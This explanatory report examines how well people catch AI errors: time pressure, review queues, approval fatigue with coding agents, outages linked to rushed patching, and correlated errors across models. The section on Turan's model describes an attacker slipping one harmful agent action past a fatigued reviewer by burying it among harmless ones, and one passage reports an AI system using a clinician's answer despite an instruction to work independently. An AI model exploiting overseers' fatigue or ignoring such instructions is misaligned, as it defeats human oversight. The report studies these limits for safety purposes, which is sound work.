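|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer increased over-reliance by a statistically significant 18 percentage points. These participants cut their average time from 76 seconds to 41, yet their accuracy fell by only 3 points, compared with 15 points for people without AI. Relying on the AI was a reasonable way to cope with the deadline, even though it led participants to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

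Accuracy alone would not show most of this change. If the AI ranked 10% of calls wrongly and a dispatcher's catch rate fell by the same 18 points, the dispatcher would miss nearly 2 more wrong rankings per 100 calls.

People also differ widely around these averages. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely on the AI in the second half. The half of participants who relied on the AI least were more accurate with it than the AI alone or people without it. The other half generally did no better than the AI alone. The share of AI errors a network catches may therefore depend a good deal on who is on duty.

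### Military decisions

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack, some clearly did not, and others required weighing a military advantage against a risk to civilians or infrastructure.

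Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified scenarios, 2% of the clearly unjustified ones and 60% of the moral dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or the time limit on these rates. Participants may still have followed bad advice, because extra attacks in some scenarios could cancel out extra refusals in others. The study does not give the number of wrong recommendations or how often people followed them.

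People did feel slightly less responsible with AI and with less time to decide. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4 seconds. The experiment did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) directly measured how people respond to wrong advice. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had attended university. Each person had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

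In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. These rates understate how many AI errors a person would pass on, because the study counted only these switches as automation bias and left out people who had already made the AI's mistake before seeing its advice.

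Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. Cadets responded sensibly to information about reliability, changing their answers almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told testing was still going on. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

Other explanations are possible, however. Cadets changed their answers less often whatever the source of the advice. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice trials compared with 52% for the public, where guessing would give 50%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took part in different years, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Finally, the researchers did not separate the effects of the 7-second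 and 10-second limits, so the study can't show whether training protects people from haste.

### Bad advice without a deadline

People can make serious mistakes with AI advice even when nobody is timing them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient with no AI help, with an AI-predicted probability of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had emergencies and low ones to those who did not.

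Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% drop in performance means they no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases at all, and a larger drop means they tended to mistake each for the other. Some of the misleading predictions were for cases that nurses handled easily on their own.

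The notes did little to prevent this, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had. The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. If so, extra time alone would not have helped them catch many more errors.

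These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't show how the tool would perform on an ordinary ward. If very misleading predictions were rare, average results could improve while a few patients fared much worse.

### Does haste increase over-reliance?

The evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on AI is mixed, and it differs between two outcomes that are easy to confuse. Some researchers still treat the effect as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026), an experiment on coding with AI tools, uses it to check a new measure of reliance. The measure passes if people with one hour for a task score higher than people with four.

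Haste fairly consistently makes people give more weight to AI advice. The pathologists' scores rose, and so did reliance in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. It is less clear whether this makes people accept more wrong answers. When the face-matching system made an error, participants' accuracy fell by 31% under low time pressure, 45% under medium pressure and 44% under high pressure. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition.

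Evidence from older experiments is also mixed. Salatino and colleagues describe work by Tatasciore and Loft in which people managing unmanned vehicles detected fewer AI errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. Salatino and colleagues also describe a baggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey, with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds, in which people agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can rely on a system less overall and still accept many of its errors.

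Part of the disagreement may come from which step is rushed. Swaroop and colleagues summarise experiments by Cao and others in which people made a first judgement, saw AI advice and could then revise. Cutting the time for the first judgement did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and cutting the time for revision usually reduced it. In terms of the drift-diffusion model, people may begin the revision with a starting point closer to their first answer, and when hurried they don't have time to move away from it. If the AI's answer appears first, the starting point may be closer to that answer instead.

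This would explain why Swaroop and colleagues found the clearest effect when advice came with the puzzle. It doesn't fully explain their results, because over-reliance also rose slightly in the group that answered before seeing the advice. Hurried people probably do let more AI errors through when they see the advice before forming their own view. The strongest evidence is Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, but its estimate of 18 points comes from one artificial task.

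### From experiments to real work

People in a real control room are unlikely to catch AI errors at the same rate as participants in an experiment, partly because experiments need enough errors to study. The AI gave second-best or wrong advice on 40% of the alien puzzles, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The catch rate may therefore be lower at work, where a good AI system can run for days without an obvious mistake. But an experiment with a realistic error rate can have too few errors to give a clear answer, as happened in the face-matching experiment, which had two per condition.

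Online participants may differ from professionals too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about teaching. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Experiments on the public may therefore overstate how often professionals accept bad advice, although the tutors' error rate was also high.

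The form of time pressure also matters. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually face a pile of samples rather than a countdown for each one, so they can spend longer on a difficult case by taking time from an easy one. But a short experiment does not capture the fatigue that builds up over many reviews.

Real dispatchers also have sources of information that a laboratory task leaves out, such as a caller's breathing or a colleague's opinion. The Swedish and Copenhagen trials studied professionals at work with these sources available, but neither varied how much time the dispatchers had.

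## What happens when reviewers cannot keep up

When reviewers have a backlog rather than a deadline for each item, the time they can spend on one item depends on how fast others arrive. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly the backlog can grow.

### The reviewer as a queue

Suppose an AI system sends doubtful cases to one reviewer, who takes them in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and the reviewer can complete an average of μ per hour. The standard model also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If λ is less than μ, the number of cases waiting or under review averages λ / (μ − λ) in the long run. Dividing this by the arrival rate gives the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review:

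mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

The chance that a case takes longer than t is

P(longer than t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

The table applies these formulas to a reviewer who can complete 12 cases an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Average cases waiting or under review | Mean time | Share taking over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 10 min | 22% |
| 9 | 3 | 20 min | 47% |
| 11 | 11 | 60 min | 78% |
| 11.5 | 23 | 120 min | 88% |

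At 9 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is busy 75% of the time. Two more arrivals an hour add 22% to the workload but triple the mean time from arrival to decision, from 20 minutes to 60. They also raise the share of cases that miss a 15-minute deadline from 47% to 78%. The reviewer needs spare time to work through cases that arrive in clusters, because idle minutes from a quiet spell can't be used later.

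If an action goes ahead at the deadline unless the reviewer objects, a review finished after the deadline cannot stop an error. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors they see in time would then catch about 32% of all errors at 9 arrivals an hour and 13% at 11. If the action waits for approval instead, fewer errors get through, but the delay can also cause harm, as it would if an ambulance had to wait.

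These are long-run averages. If the queue starts empty, the mean time takes several hours to level off with 9 arrivals an hour and days with 11, so a brief surge does less harm than the table suggests. But real alerts tend to arrive in clusters, because one fault can set off many of them, and this makes queues longer than the model predicts. If arrivals stay above 12 an hour, the queue keeps growing. At 14 an hour, it grows by 2 cases every hour.

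### Checking less

μ is fixed in the model, but a reviewer can raise it by checking less. With 11 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from 5 minutes to about 4 minutes 17 seconds lets the reviewer handle 14 cases an hour and brings the mean time back to 20 minutes.

Reviewing faster can be the right choice. In the example with a 15-minute deadline, the faster reviewer catches more errors overall unless their catch rate on the cases they reach in time falls from 60% to below about 25%. But a manager can see the queue shrink without seeing the errors that reviewers miss. Some of those errors also come back as new work. If the reviewer had to redo about 15% of the hurried reviews, the mean time for each pass would return to 60 minutes.

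People who supervise AI agents seem to respond similarly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying close attention to what they approve. Each request may depend on a long record of plans, tool calls and intermediate results, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read, so users turn to quicker checks. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that its code was correct if it passed its tests.

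Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills reviewers need. If so, the catch rate could stay low even after the queue clears. They warn of a feedback loop as well, since careless oversight can shape models that developers train on human feedback. But this is a position paper, and part of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. They make a good case that approval fatigue is common, but give no measure of how much it lowers the catch rate.

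### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have measured a similar problem for longer. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. Most made no sound, but staff still heard an average of 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms the researchers examined, 88.8% were false.

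For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and classified each alarm by whether it required action. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ordinary ward required none. The more of these nonactionable alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

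Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would a simple queue, since a nurse with many alarms reaches each one later. The researchers watched ordinary shifts and did not vary the number of alarms, so they could not fully separate the two explanations. Ignoring an alarm is also often reasonable when 99 in 100 need no action. The Copenhagen dispatchers may have made a similar judgement, since fewer than one in five of their alerts was right.

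### When more review makes a system less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how fatigue would affect the approval of an AI coding agent's actions. A software guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. In the model, this person catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. Each further review then lowers their reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

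r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action and ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C = 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran this simulated reviewer on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The last two groups counted as dangerous. Turan chose hard cases, such as a disguised command to delete files, or a deletion that looks alarming but does no harm. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and an AI model scored the rest. The next table compares the best threshold with sending everything to the reviewer.

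| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer is worse in each case because harmless actions use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. But this result comes mostly from the assumed fatigue curve. Averaging the formula over 125 reviews with C = 25, without using any of the data on actions, gives a miss rate of about 52%, close to the 57% in the table. Turan acknowledges this and presents the result as a reason to study real reviewers.

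The formula also shows when an extra review does harm. Suppose the reviewer has reached the point where fatigue starts, and that enough cases will follow to bring their reliability down to 20%. Sending one more case catches a danger with probability p × r, where p is the chance that the case is dangerous. It also takes 2 points from each later review until the floor, which costs (r − 0.2) × q catches in total, where q is the share of later cases that are dangerous. The extra review therefore helps only if

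p > q × (1 − 0.2 / r)

For a fresh reviewer (r = 1), a case is worth sending only if its risk is at least 80% of the average risk of the cases that follow. About two-thirds of the actions in Turan's set were dangerous, so the threshold there is a 53% chance of danger. In ordinary use, most actions are harmless and the threshold is far lower, but many routine actions would still fall below it. The claim that more review can reduce safety therefore depends on the guard being able to tell which cases carry less risk. If it can't, every case has the same p, and holding cases back from the reviewer gains nothing.

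Several features of the model are unrealistic. The reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers with rest, and fatigue depends only on the number of reviews. In the hospital study, nurses' exposure to alarms that needed no action was associated with slower responses, so the share of false alarms may matter too. The labels also reflect one person's judgement. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about rules), agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role, compared with 45 in the cautious role.

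An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% stopped the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. After 250, both guards let the harmful action through about 80% of the time, so sending fewer actions for review meant the attacker needed more harmless ones but didn't prevent the attack.

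### How much review a system needs

Two AI systems with nearly the same error rate can create very different amounts of work for reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study called READY that compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

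A gap like this can arise when one system is better at signalling which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time. To raise that to 76%, reviewers must correct 6 errors in every 100 cases. If they correct every error they see, this takes 20 reviews when 3 in 10 of the cases they review contain an error, but only 10 when 6 in 10 do.

The difference between sending 39.2% of cases to a review queue and sending 29.6% can decide whether review works at all. If each system handled 30 cases an hour and one person could review 12, the first would send 11.8 cases an hour to review and the second 8.9. The mean time to a completed review would be over four hours for the first system and 19 minutes for the second. A buyer who compared only the systems' accuracy would not see this difference in delay.

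Even when there are enough reviewers, they may look for the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues also describe a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a specific fault.

Wang and colleagues' own analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents is consistent with this. An AI annotator judged that human review could have caught the error in 31 of the runs, and that an independent AI judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 70. Nobody reran the tasks with these checks in place, so the figures are only judgements about what might have helped. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, so a reviewer who starts from the final result has a long record to search.

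### The outages of November 2026

Security teams face the same kind of queue when AI tools search software for flaws. Each flaw needs a fix (a patch), which staff should test before installing because a change to one program can break others that depend on it. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that reach these teams. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

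In the week from 12 November, a series of large American systems failed. Microsoft's email service went down for millions of users. On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide. On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble accessing their money, and Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. An internal system failure at United Airlines delayed departures. On Tuesday 17 November, several Apple services failed, as did the network that National Security Agency (NSA) staff use for classified messages.

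Early on, officials saw no indication of a coordinated cyberattack, according to the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, told reporters that the events were distinct and had different causes, as Tucker and Toropin (2026) report in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*.

The NSA disruption, which lasted three days, has the clearest official link to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to security patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, in an interview covered in *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026). *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes him as saying that the patching had caused some systems "to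 not come back up when you patch them as expected". Several other sources gave CBS News the same explanation for *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

The claim that AI found the PHP flaws came from people around Congress, and Clayton's remark does not establish it. Three unnamed people told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, then told Forlini on the record that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages.

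On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking glitches to real-time AI security patching, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

The evidence for the other failures is weaker or suggests other causes. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, blamed a "latent bug" and a "perfect storm" of events for the outage. Nadella also said that AI was finding flaws so fast that Microsoft had to release fixes at once instead of testing them as carefully as before. This confirms that Microsoft was rushing fixes, but not that the rush caused this outage.

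| Failure | Cause given by officials or the company | Link to rushed patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| NSA network | Patches for PHP | Patches confirmed; AI link from Warner's office and unnamed sources |
| Bank of America | Real-time AI security patching | Confirmed by its chief executive |
| JPMorgan Chase | A technical issue | Warner's office and unnamed sources |
| Microsoft email | A "latent bug" | Haste confirmed in general, not as the cause |
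| Apple services | An internal update | No direct evidence |
| Air traffic | Replacement of old network equipment | Unlikely |

The air-traffic failure began with a router that technicians had just installed at a small radar site in Arkansas. In *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that replacing copper wires with fibre went badly wrong and overwhelmed older equipment. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, gave a similar but broader explanation, saying that new technology had overwhelmed very old computer systems. The headline's claim that AI was responsible goes further than the evidence, at least for air traffic.

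Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rates the Washington Sun's account as misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had publicly given other explanations. This objection is good for air traffic but leaves the JPMorgan case open. It is less convincing for the NSA, because routine maintenance can include installing patches, and Clayton had already mentioned patches. Crosscheck also published its verdict six days before Moynihan's explanation.

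Rubio said the causes were distinct, but the same pressure could still be behind several of them. Different teams can install different faulty patches in the same week because they are all short of time to test. That shortage is hard to prove from the outages alone, because installing more patches causes more failures even if testing is just as careful. If 1 patch in 500 caused a serious failure, 170 patches a month would produce about one failure every three months, and 1,400 would produce nearly three a month.

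Some people in the industry say that testing has suffered. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test updates fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. If so, reviewing the same screen for longer would catch little. Barmann cites the New York Times reporter Dustin Volz, who says that companies have also stopped waiting until a weekend night to install patches and now install them midweek, when a failure affects more people.

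Slowing down also has risks. Attackers have similar AI tools, and once a flaw is known they can use it against anyone who hasn't fixed it. According to VandeHei and Allen, Google said in the same week that it had identified the first attackers to use AI to find weaknesses and carry out attacks with no person involved. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse.

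How long to test a patch depends partly on how soon attackers are likely to exploit the flaw it fixes. Another day of testing is worthwhile if it reduces the expected damage from a faulty patch by more than the expected damage from an attack that day. A flaw that anyone on the internet can reach may justify an almost immediate fix, while one on an isolated internal network can usually wait. Installing a patch on a few machines first can also reveal some faults before they spread.

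Steinhauer expects the surge in patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems in old software. That would bring λ back down without any change in how people review, but only if companies remove old flaws faster than new software adds them.

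## When several checks fail together

When errors slip past a reviewer, people often add another check. If each of two checks misses 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But if 30% of each check's misses have a shared cause that makes both checks miss the same error, about 3.5% of errors get through, more than three times as many.

### The beta-factor model

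The 3.5% comes from the beta-factor model, which engineers use for common-cause failures, where one cause disables several components. For example, a plant may have two sensors in case one breaks, but the spare doesn't help if a technician has miscalibrated both. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led the development of methods for dealing with such failures.

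The model gives each component a failure probability p and attributes a share of it, β, to the common cause. It treats this shared part as all-or-nothing: when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails at once, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. The remaining failures are independent. For k checks,

probability that all k checks miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

In the example, this is 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349.

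| Checks | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed if 30% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% |

Adding checks cannot bring the share of errors that get through below βp, which is 3% here, but lowering p or β can. If each check's miss rate, p, is halved to 5%, 1.6% of errors get past two checks. If β is halved to 15% instead, 2.2% do.

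The all-or-nothing rule is only an approximation, because real causes often affect some checks and spare others. It is also hard to know β in advance. Most models of this kind rely on operating data, as Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, and a newly installed AI system has none.

### Majority votes

Instead of requiring an error to get past every check, an organisation can let several checkers vote. The case for this goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100% as the jury grows. For three voters who are each right with probability q,

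accuracy of the majority = 3q² − 2q³

If three voters are each right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If 30% of each voter's errors come from a common cause, the majority is wrong about 4.4% of the time. Even an unlimited number of such voters would be wrong 3% of the time, slightly more often than three independent ones.

Votes from AI systems can be far from independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared trading signals from three language models by different developers. If the votes had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was actually right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, on a scale where 1 means they always err together.

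Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a number of effective votes. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven developers judged questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation on the main set of questions was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. More judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Across three sets of questions, the majority was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent votes would have been, and it never clearly beat the best single judge.

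When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time on the main set. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous. An operator who treats a unanimous verdict as near-certain would be badly overconfident.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because many of the sentences were ambiguous and the correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The same standard probably makes people look better than they should in Kohli's comparison, where human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

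### Where shared errors come from

Two checks on the same model share most of its weaknesses. Checks on different models can still share errors if the developers used much of the same training data. Researchers call heavy reliance on one model or a few similar ones algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that each decision-maker can gain by adopting the same scoring rule, yet the group may do worse than if its members made separate, noisier judgements, because the failures coincide.

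Agents that run on different models can also fail together when they share an input, as with the outdated notice that a bridge was closed.

A human reviewer who sees the AI's answer before judging can also repeat its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms already marked by a first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist. The second readers missed about 12% of cancers overall, but they missed 32 of the 52 that the first reader had missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the first reader's, they would have missed about 6 of those 52.

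Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, which explains part of this overlap. The second readers always saw the first reader's marks, so the study can't show how many of these cancers they would have missed on their own. But they did not simply defer to the AI. Their odds of correcting a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a human, mainly because they dismissed the AI's false alarms.

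A person's answer can also influence an AI system's. *From Tool to Teammate* found signs that an AI system had drawn on a clinician's answer despite an instruction to analyse the case independently first.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

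Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

Agreement on wrong answers could rise with accuracy even if better models don't reason more alike. The questions that strong models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option, and mistakes in the answer key would also make strong models appear to fail together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what its users expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. Those choices could partly explain the rise with accuracy. But a network that relies on several strong models to check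 each other has the same problem whatever the reason for their agreement.

More recent tests also show strong overlap in errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal exam question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote missed questions because the models that answered correctly were often outnumbered.

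*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

Pairwise correlations between models can understate how often all of them fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. Every model failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. A common cause of the beta-factor kind would produce this result. However, the estimate is based on 17 problems, and a fault in the answer key or the automatic grading would also make every model appear to fail a problem.

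### Does it help to mix different models?

Buying the second check from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

probability that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

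The correlation between the models' text answers was 0.25. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have the same correlation, about 3.3% of errors would get past both, so the 3.5% in the opening example is realistic.

The researchers also used two methods to estimate each model's judgement from its internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing across families didn't help more because a lower correlation changes only the second term of the formula, and a less accurate partner can cancel the gain. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but the developer's name is a poor guide to choosing them.

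How differently models write may be a better guide to whether they will fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured the similarity of two models' replies to the same prompts by compressing the text together, since shared patterns make the file smaller. Choosing groups of five models for diversity on this measure brought a useful but modest gain, with about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

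Shared errors are also hard to notice, because no disagreement draws attention to them. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be proved without an answer key. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses the error.

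Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose, and doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out of every job or loan. Raghavan is one of the two researchers who formalised the idea of monoculture. The paper is mostly about fairness to individuals, but simultaneous failure is a separate concern. A network that can absorb ten errors over a week may not cope with ten in the same minute.

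### Identical agents on a crowded road

People and AI systems can also make bad decisions together when they neither check each other's work nor exchange messages. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had drivers choose between two identical roads over many rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. In each round, a broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the round before.

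With this tip alone, groups of 50 agents running on one GPT model averaged 64 minutes per trip. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it, and this pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. At a split of 47 to 3, any one agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

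People handled the same warning much better, with six groups of 20 averaging 61.8 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced.

In September 2026, the researchers ran 24 mixed rooms of 20 seats, and each room had both the tip and the warning. Eight rooms had 5 AI agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. The table also includes the all-human and all-AI groups for comparison.

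| AI agents among 20 drivers | Share on the busier road | Average trip, people | Average trip, AI agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 62 min | – | 62 min |
| 5 | 57% | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 59% | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 76% | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |
| 20 | 97% | – | 96 min | 96 min |

As the share of agents rose, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, the five people took it 91% of the time. This brought the split almost as close to even as they could make it, but there were too few of them to balance the traffic.

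Ezaki and colleagues warn that the experiment gives limited evidence about the causal effect of the proportion of agents. Rooms that needed more people were filled first, so the mix of people and agents was tied to the order in which participants arrived. The researchers also changed the plan after seeing early results and completed some rooms under the revised plan. The all-human and all-AI groups took part at other times.

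The size of the effect also depends on the model. The warning also lengthened average trips for a Claude model and a Gemini model, but only by 3 to 5 minutes. With reasoning switched on, the original GPT model's trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. Agents running a newer GPT model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default setting even without the warning.

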